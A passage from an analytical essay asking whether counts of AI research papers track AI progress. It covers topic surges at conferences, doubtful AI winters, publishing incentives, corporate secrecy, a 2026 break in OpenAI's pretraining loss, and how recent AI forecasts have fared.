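|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | under 340 (2022) | under 3.9% | 3,720 | 18.8% |
| Diffusion models | 128 (2022) | 1.5% | 2,101 | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 5.6% | 1,202 | 6.1% |

Reinforcement learning, which trains programs by rewarding success, is their example of steady growth. The number of papers on it increased 8.7-fold while the conferences grew 8.1-fold, so its share of papers rose only slightly. Diffusion models' share reached 11.8 percent in 2024 and then fell slightly, even though the number of papers on them kept rising.

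The number of papers about neither language models nor diffusion models also grew, by at least 60 percent between 2022 and 2025. It is easier to see one subject replacing another within narrow areas. At CVPR, neural radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 papers in 2023. A rival method called Gaussian splatting appeared the following year and reached 38 papers in 2025.

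### What counts as a transition

Khanbayov and Kurban define a topical phase transition as a topic staying marginal for several years and then surging at several conferences within one to three years. They don't say how small "marginal" is or how large a surge has to be, so two readers could classify the same topic differently. They say reinforcement learning has no "statistically identifiable inflection point", but they report no test for one.

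They use a firmer rule to check whether surges can be predicted. A topic "explodes" if its highest yearly count in 2023–2025 is at least three times its count in 2022. Only 30 of the 223 topics with at least ten papers in 2022 exploded.

But the rule detects large growth, whether or not it is sudden. A topic that grew by 45 percent every year would triple in three years without any jump. The threshold is also lower than it looks, because the conferences themselves grew 2.3-fold from 2022 to 2025. A topic whose share of papers rose from 3 to 4 percent over that period would have tripled its paper count, and so would have counted as exploding. Khanbayov and Kurban think a relative threshold avoids dependence on the field's overall growth, but it would do so only if they applied it to each topic's share of papers.

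Diffusion models and language models would pass any sensible test for a boom. In three years the share of papers on diffusion models rose about sevenfold, and the share on language models rose almost fivefold or more. The number of ACL papers under the narrower label "large language models" went from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, but some of that rise reflects a change of name, since the older label "pre-trained language models" had peaked in 2021. The broader count in the table avoids most of this problem.

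The surges were hard to predict. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for warning signs, such as rapid early growth at several conferences, and flagged 71 topics using data up to 2022. Of these, 19 exploded, as did another 11 that they hadn't flagged. Their method did about twice as well as picking topics at random. The study covers only nine years and one major upheaval, so it can't show that AI has usually changed this way.

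### Changes of method since the 1990s

Hao covers a longer period, using arXiv abstracts from 1993 to 2018, and describes three shifts. Researchers first moved from encoding knowledge by hand to machine learning, so words such as "logic" and "rule" became less common and words such as "data" and "network" more common. Neural networks overtook other kinds of machine learning after 2012, when a team led by Geoffrey Hinton won an image recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Reinforcement learning surged a few years later, after the success of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program trained that way.

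Hao describes the rise of reinforcement learning as a sudden shift, while Khanbayov and Kurban use it as their example of steady growth. Both may be right, because the conference data begin in 2017, when the surge Hao describes was already under way. Whether a topic's growth looks sudden can depend on the year the data start.

Hao also writes that a different technique has dominated every decade since the 1950s. The data cover only the last three of these six periods, and Hao describes the 1990s and 2000s as a time of steady competition between several methods, which seems inconsistent with that claim. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Hao that the 2020s should be no different, so the era of deep learning might soon end. But language models and diffusion models are both forms of deep learning, so the sudden changes of the early 2020s took place within that approach.

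In *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (2022), Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues trace AI research back to 1970. They collected 594 AI terms from online glossaries, found about 1.1 million papers that used them, and grouped terms that often appear together into 15 specialities. Logic programming and some other symbolic work declined around 1995. Neural networks, data mining and face recognition grew rapidly soon afterwards, and later deep learning grew as optimization declined.

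Gargiulo and colleagues' timeline also has expert systems emerging around 1995, roughly a decade after the boom. *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI* (Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne, 2022) instead reports that the theme of expert systems declined throughout 1990 to 2022, which fits the rest of the evidence much better. Gargiulo and colleagues searched titles and abstracts, and since databases hold few abstracts from the 1980s, they probably missed much of the boom. They also grouped expert systems with software agents, which became popular later.

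Belfiore and colleagues come closest to finding the staggered pattern of the invented field. They divided 257,000 papers into seven periods and looked for themes that were both well developed and closely connected to the rest of AI. Reasoning and software agents met this standard from 1995 to 2004, genetic algorithms (programs that improve solutions by imitating evolution) from 1995 to 2009, data mining from 2005 to 2014, and deep learning from 2015. But the standard depends on how topics connect and doesn't measure how many papers each theme had. The software also returned only six to nine themes per period, so a theme could vanish from the results just by missing the cutoff, which Belfiore and colleagues suspect happened to data mining after 2014.

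The popularity of other topics barely changed. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) sorted 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences into 150 topics. Between 1990 and 2021, 45 topics became more popular, 34 became less popular, and 71 stayed roughly stable. Even the largest topic of the early 1990s, an early type of neural network, lost its lead gradually.

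How evenly researchers spread their work across topics changed more clearly. Topics became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal after that, a turning point that a count of all AI papers would not show. Zhou and colleagues attribute this shift to the rise of deep learning. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) similarly reports that topics were more closely linked in 2019–2020 than in 2013–2016, which is consistent with stagnating or declining diversity.

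### Citations to the two approaches

Neural networks recovered slowly in the citation record, but their success came as a shock in computer vision. In the citation ratio that Cardon and colleagues calculated, neural networks clearly moved ahead in the mid-1990s after a long symbolic lead, more than fifteen years before Hinton's team won the image recognition contest. A computer vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the leading figures in the room were "all floored" by the contest result.

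However, the reversal may have happened later than it appears to in the citation series. The series starts in 1935, before there was much literature on either approach, so its dates are presumably those of the cited works. If so, since the citing papers run to early 2018, the many deep learning papers published after 2012 would have raised the score of neural network research from the 1990s. This bias makes the date of the reversal less certain, but it makes the earlier lead of symbolic AI more convincing, since symbolic AI led despite it.

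### Keyword bursts and a doubtful winter

Vasan and West (2018), in *Measuring scientific buzz*, applied a standard burst-detection algorithm to the keywords of AI papers in Web of Science from 1990 to 2016. The algorithm finds periods when a keyword is unusually common and gives each burst a weight. Vasan and West found no powerful bursts between 2005 and 2012 and took this as a sign of an AI winter.

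These years come after the second winter, which is usually said to have ended in 1993 or 2000, and they include the start of deep learning. By the same reasoning, the 1990s should have been a summer, because the strongest burst by far, "neural networks", lasted from 1991 to 2000. That period overlaps the second winter whichever end date is used.

A lack of bursts has more ordinary explanations. Vasan and West's chart shows only the ten strongest, so smaller surges don't appear. If several methods grew side by side, as Hao describes for the 2000s, no single burst would stand out. Changes in Web of Science's conference coverage after 2006 could also have altered the mix of keywords.

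Another of Vasan and West's charts casts doubt on the supposed winter, since the number of new keywords peaked in 2006, 2009 and 2012, all within that period. They call their analysis preliminary, and it is best to treat this winter as an artefact of the method until someone finds it in other data.

Their figures on how long keywords last are more useful. Nearly 80 percent of new keywords didn't reappear after their first year. At this level of detail, AI seems to be in constant upheaval, but nearly half of the field looks stable when sorted into the 150 topics that Zhou and colleagues used. So how punctuated the field appears depends partly on how finely an analyst divides it.

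### The Semantic Web as a missing wave

The 2000s may also look quiet because historians often leave out the Semantic Web. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) argue in *Semantic Web And Software Agents* that AI history consists of many overlapping hype cycles, one for each technique, and that the usual accounts omit this large one. Tim Berners-Lee, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed the Semantic Web in 2001. They wanted to label information on web pages so that programs could interpret it and software agents could act on people's behalf, for example by scheduling meetings.

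The Semantic Web drew on logic and knowledge representation, both core subjects of symbolic AI, but the Association for Computing Machinery classifies it under information systems. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen examined 16 published illustrations of AI's history and found that none mentioned the Semantic Web or software agents. The illustrations typically showed the period as an AI winter.

To combine the 16 illustrations, they rescaled each one so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest −10. This makes the peaks equally high and the troughs equally low in every illustration, however mild its author meant them to be. The combined curve is therefore good evidence of when people think the winters happened, but not of how deep they were.

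Pitkäranta and Hyvönen are less convincing on the size of the missing wave. They report 3.41 million Google Scholar results for the Semantic Web, compared with 7.25 million for artificial intelligence. But the same method gave more results for software agents (5.94 million) than for machine learning (5.47 million), which isn't believable. When they searched for the exact phrase "software agents", they found only about 85,000 results in total for 1970 to 2024. The larger figures presumably include documents that contain both words in unrelated places. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen themselves call their counts indicative.

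Searching for the exact phrase gives a more plausible history. It returned 463 results for 1990–94, 6,320 for 1995–99 and 16,700 at its peak in 2005–09. Results for 2020–24 were only 18 percent below the peak, so research on agents seems to have levelled off rather than collapsed. But science as a whole grew by about 5 percent a year, so the phrase's share of all papers would have fallen by around 60 percent.

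Belfiore and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their theme of reasoning, agents and semantics disappears from 2005, just as the phrase reaches its peak. But they included only papers that mentioned "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or one of two similar phrases. Lassila has suggested that researchers avoided the term AI at the time because people viewed it negatively. If so, their papers would have dropped out of an AI count while the research continued. The decline may also have been partly real, since Hendler asked in a 2007 editorial where all the intelligent agents were.

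Including the Semantic Web would raise any AI count for the 2000s that leaves it out. Its omission might explain part of the slower growth after 1995 in Muehlhauser and Sinick's count, if Microsoft listed this research under a subject heading for the web instead of AI.

### Gradual totals and punctuated topics

The total number of papers can grow steadily while their subjects change suddenly, as the conference papers from 2017 to 2025 show. Language models went from a minor subject to almost a fifth of all papers in three years, while the total kept growing at about the same rate as before. Only some topics changed this abruptly, and many others kept a steady share.

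A smooth total is compatible with overlapping waves of topics but isn't evidence for them, because almost any combination of topic trends can produce one, including steady growth in every topic. An analyst who defines the topics after seeing the data can always find a few that surged. To test the idea, an analyst would have to choose the topics and decide how large a jump counts as a surge before seeing the data, and then measure each topic's share of publications.

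Overlapping waves of research could explain why people remember a bust in the years after 1987 even though the number of AI papers doubled. Specialists in expert systems would have watched their subject shrink as others moved into neural networks. The burst of neural network keywords from 1991 fits this explanation, but it doesn't show what happened to symbolic AI. Separate yearly counts of symbolic and neural network papers would settle this, and researchers could make them with the search terms Cardon and colleagues have already written for both.

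A change of subject also isn't necessarily an advance. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) found that new performance records, including those on 385 AI tasks, come in bursts between long plateaus. But topic counts alone can't show whether those bursts coincide with surges in papers.

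## Whether more papers mean more progress

Forecasters who infer steady progress from steady paper counts assume that the number of papers tracks the amount of research done, and that research turns into progress at a constant rate. Either assumption can fail while the count stays steady, so a field could stall even as it publishes more every year, or advance quickly in a year when the count hardly changes.

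### Papers and research effort

Muehlhauser and Sinick counted AI papers partly to improve forecasts. Some people predict AI from the progress made per calendar year, but the two thought that funding, computing power and quality-adjusted researcher-years would be better guides. In a footnote, they add theory imported from other fields, such as statistics, to that list. A paper count comes closest to measuring researcher-years, but it doesn't adjust for the quality of the researchers. Muehlhauser and Sinick also warn that their figures mostly capture the quantity of research rather than its quality.

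Their post also lets us compare the growth in papers with the growth in researchers and funding. Between 1995 and 2005, the number of researchers across all sciences in OECD countries grew by about 3.3 percent a year, while the number of AI papers grew by about 8 percent a year. Either AI was drawing people from other subjects or each researcher was publishing more. Only the first would clearly mean that more effort was going into AI, and we can't tell the two apart from these figures.

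Funding grew faster than the number of papers. The budget of the National Science Foundation division that funds most of the agency's AI research rose by 530 percent from 1996 to 2011, or about 13 percent a year. The number of AI papers rose about 3.4-fold over roughly the same period, so the division's budget per paper nearly doubled. Inflation explains some of this, and the division also funds work on human-computer interaction and information systems. Still, anyone using paper counts to estimate funding would have underestimated this budget's growth.

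People can inflate citations as well as paper counts, so citations are not an easy way to correct for quality. Muehlhauser and Sinick cite research on journal editors who press authors to add references to the editors' own journals. One finance journal had an impact factor (roughly, citations per recent article) of 2.731, but only 0.748 without its citations to itself. Muehlhauser and Sinick also considered the age of the works that papers cite. Newer references could mean that a field is moving quickly or just following fashions.

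### Publishing habits

Researchers need papers to get jobs, grants and promotions, so the number they write from a given amount of work depends partly on what committees reward. *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences* (Azad and Banu, 2024) studied 87,137 papers from 11 leading conferences between 2014 and 2023. At CVPR in 2023, about 1 percent of authors had their names on more than half of the papers. One researcher appeared on over 80 papers across the 11 conferences that year.

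Each paper counts once, so adding a famous co-author doesn't raise the count. But if one person can be on 80 papers in a year, authorship is weak evidence of how much work someone did on a paper, and a group large enough to produce that many papers has a lot of freedom over how finely to divide its results.

Output at IJCAI, one of the oldest AI conferences, levelled off while output at the others kept growing. Azad and Banu attribute this to a rule that limits each author to eight submissions a year. In recent years, less than 3 percent of IJCAI's papers had an author with at least five papers at the same meeting.

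I doubt the rule explains the whole plateau.

 

The organisers also decide how many submissions to accept, and that decision alone could cause a plateau. The eight-paper cap can also block students' papers, since a senior researcher who has reached the limit can't co-author a ninth submission. But a student may be able to send the paper to another conference, in which case the cap moves papers elsewhere without reducing research. A count of IJCAI papers alone would then suggest that research had stalled when it hadn't. Comparing submissions just before and after the cap took effect would show how much it mattered.

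Language models now have the opposite effect, because they make papers quicker to write. Suppose writing takes 30 percent of the time a paper needs, and AI halves the writing time. Each paper then takes 15 percent less time, so the same people can produce about 18 percent more papers without doing any more research per paper. In a field growing by 9 percent a year, that is about two years' growth. The count would rise by this amount once, over the time researchers took to adopt the tools, and the rise would look the same as one caused by more effort.

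### Results that companies keep private

Much of the research behind today's leading models never becomes a paper. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal record of how well its models predict text. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded with the equivalent curve for Anthropic, a rival company, and said that labs rarely share such data.

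The same secrecy affects outside reviewers. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, unusual access so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

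A constant level of secrecy would lower the paper count without affecting its growth rate, but growing secrecy would lower both. If total research effort grew by 20 percent a year for five years while the share done in companies that publish nothing rose from 10 to 40 percent, published work would grow by only about 11 percent a year. None of these sources gives the size of the unpublished share, so nobody can use them to correct a paper count. The error is probably largest for the last few years and for the research closest to the most capable models.

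### Steady progress from growing effort

Even a perfect measure of effort wouldn't settle how fast a field is advancing. Hajkowicz and colleagues mention a productivity slump in science, in which researchers put in more effort for the same or smaller results. They cite, among others, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a 2020 article by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. Its framework is a simple product:

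rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

The article's best-known example is computer chips. Chip density kept doubling at a steady rate while research effort grew exponentially. Each doubling eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

If the same were true of AI, effort could grow by 15 percent a year while productivity fell by 13 percent, and the two would cancel out. After thirty years, researchers would be publishing 66 times as many papers a year for the same annual improvement.

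One explanation is that people find the easier ideas first. Let A be the level of knowledge and S the amount of effort, and suppose that

growth rate of A = c · S · A^(−β)

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If S grows at a continuous rate n, the growth rate of A settles at n/β. Now let effort stop growing without shrinking. After t years, the rate of progress has dropped to

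1 / (1 + nt)

of what it was. Growth of 15 percent a year means n is about 0.14, so a six-year standstill in effort would cut the rate of progress to 54 percent of its old level.

This matters for how to read the AI winters. A field whose output stops growing passes the easiest test, because the yearly number of papers never falls, but its progress could still slow by almost half. By the same reasoning, the slowdown in publication growth that Muehlhauser and Sinick found after 1995, from at least 15 percent a year to about 8, should eventually have cut the rate of progress by around 40 percent. Deep learning followed instead, and the equation may have missed it because it leaves out computing power, which kept growing whatever AI researchers did. That growth is also a good reason not to forecast AI from papers alone.

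### A few large advances or many small ones

A publication count gives every paper the same weight. The 1986 article on backpropagation adds one to the total for its year, and so does a paper nobody read. This hardly matters if progress comes from thousands of small improvements, because the differences average out, but if it comes from a handful of large ones, the total is a poor guide to when they will arrive.

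In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training AI models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested individual innovations on small models and added estimates from other studies, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's advantage also grows with the amount of computing power used, so much of the benefit arrived years after its inventors published it in 2017. A chart of papers by year would place much of that advance too early and give it too little weight.

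AI Impacts, a research group, searched more widely for sudden jumps. Across 37 technological trends, it found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure. Many of the trends were chosen because someone already suspected a jump, so we can't use the ten events to estimate how often jumps happen. They do show that jumps happen, and a gradual rise in effort beforehand doesn't rule one out.

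### What direct measures show

The record that Pachocki published offers a more direct test. A language model first learns to predict text, a stage known as pretraining, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

L = −(1/n) Σ ln p_i

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next, and n is the number of tokens. OpenAI used text from its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a short summary from overfeed.news, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

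In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The size of the break depends heavily on the slow period before it. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, which is more than three years' progress at 0.022 a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) then reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. The gentle early slope is therefore an average of a sharp drop and a long plateau, and dividing by such a small number gives an unstable ratio. METR itself puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet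 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026), an AI-written summary on a Swedish news site.

Part of the plateau may also be an artefact. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new method needed 5 percent fewer tokens for the same text, the loss of a model with the same ability would rise from 0.91 to 0.96. That would hide progress in 2024 and make the later fall look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of test text.

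Even if the break is real, it may not reflect a burst of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people worked at a fairly even pace and the results arrived together. If they had published as they went, their papers would have shown no jump. gw thinks other explanations should have to beat this one, but doesn't insist that it is correct.

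### Measures that disagree

Other measures put the acceleration at different times, or don't show one.

| Measure | Change | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fell about 7 times as fast | From February 2026 |
| Best score on Epoch AI's capability index | Rose about twice as fast | From mid-to-late 2024 |
| Anthropic's scores on the same index | Rose about twice as fast | From late 2025 |
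| METR's time horizon | Doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 | From 2024 |
| Index based on the WeirdML V2 test | No acceleration | – |

The capability index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many tests. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), broke the index down by company. The 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's, and Anthropic had a similar one about a year later. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, so the industry didn't speed up fourfold. A chart of the best score at any time hides these differences between companies, much as a total count of papers hides differences between topics.

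EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate for Anthropic's own version of the index. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects a simpler cause, that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer trend at about tenfold a year. The exception in the table comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. In WeirdML V2, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on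 such conditions.

Loss and capability scores can diverge because the loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan explains, teaches it to solve science problems and write code. From 2023 to late 2025, most of OpenAI's progress came from this later training. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break matching the one in early 2026. METR researchers tentatively suggest that some models also make better use of long outputs, such as written reasoning, which can raise their test scores with little change in the loss.

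None of the breaks coincides with a clear change in the paper counts. In 2024, when the best capability scores began to rise twice as fast, Stanford HAI's count of AI papers grew by 6.3 percent, a little below its average annual growth over the previous decade. Papers at the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2022. Researchers published a total of about half a million AI papers in 2023 and 2024, when the loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed.

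It is too early to look for the break of February 2026 in publication counts. The year isn't over, and databases take another two or three years to fill in. Even a complete count might not help, since the relevant work took place inside one company that publishes little of it. Direct measures have limits too, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

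### CSIRO's case against another winter

In 2023, Hajkowicz and colleagues used their count to forecast whether the use of AI in research might soon fall as far as it had risen. They concluded that no new winter was close and that one resembling the earlier two might never happen. They argued that the surge was larger and broader than any before it, and that better software, cheap cloud computing and specialised chips had removed many of the technical and financial barriers of earlier decades.

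A record surge in papers is weak evidence that a boom will last. When a field grows by 17 percent a year, nearly every year sets a record, including the last one before a crash. AI papers had also spread to more fields before both winters, reaching over half of them by 1972 and over 80 percent by 1986. The 1980s boom had specialised hardware too, in the form of Lisp machines, but the market for them collapsed in 1987. Someone who reasoned this way in 1986 would have expected the boom to last.

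The argument from breadth is stronger when it is based on AI's share of each field's papers and on who funds the research. In 1986 a field needed only one AI paper to count, and even in 1990 AI made up just 0.2 percent of papers in medicine and 0.3 percent in environmental science. By 2021 the shares were 2.7 and 3.3 percent. Researchers in these fields mostly have their own funders and use AI as a tool, so a cut to AI programmes that could close an AI laboratory wouldn't give a cancer researcher any reason to stop using software that works.

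That would protect the number of papers better than it would protect progress. If funders abandoned research on AI itself, applied researchers could go on publishing for years with the methods they already had, and the total might keep rising. Hajkowicz and colleagues make the related point that widespread use isn't evidence of higher productivity. They cite a review of 62 published studies that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. All 62 would add to a count of AI papers, but none of the models was fit for clinical use, because of flaws or biases.

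The forecast has held so far. The number of AI papers reached a record in 2024, and investment and capabilities have kept rising. But three years without a winter is weak support for the reasoning behind the forecast. By the usual dates, two winters began in the 67 years from 1956 to 2023. If a winter were equally likely to begin in any year, the chance of three years without a new one would be about 91 percent.

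The paper counts also support the same conclusion for a different reason. Research probably didn't shrink worldwide in either of the earlier winters, so a fall in AI research as large as its recent rise would have no precedent. This is not evidence about whether investors will keep paying.

### How recent forecasts have fared

Forecasters who expected AI to slow down have done badly recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

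| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32 percent by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 percent by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
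| AI solves an important open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | AI had solved hundreds by October 2026 |

Todd attributes some of the error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster trend of 2024 would continue or fall back to the old one. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the two, but the faster trend continued. Paper counts would not have helped, because they grew at an ordinary rate in 2024 and gave no reason to favour the faster trend.

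Todd's other mistake was to expect scores to rise in equal steps of percentage points, which makes steady progress look like a sudden jump. On many tests, a rise from 2 to 4 percent represents as much progress as one from 10 to 20 percent, because both are doublings.

Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI automating its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised their estimate to about 75 percent. Todd puts the figure at 70 to 90 percent and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

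Naam is much less impressed in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff use AI for. At 80 percent success, task lengths extrapolated from capability scores were 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The task lengths forecast in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as those at either company. Some of the gap may come from which tasks employees choose to give to AI. But it means that forecasters can underestimate AI's test scores while overestimating the practical work it can do.

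Todd's 18 months also fall entirely within one boom. During a boom, whoever expects the fastest growth tends to score best, and people who expect a reversal look wrong until it comes. A similar review in 1986 would have favoured the optimists on the 1984 panel, but the expert systems market began to collapse in 1987.
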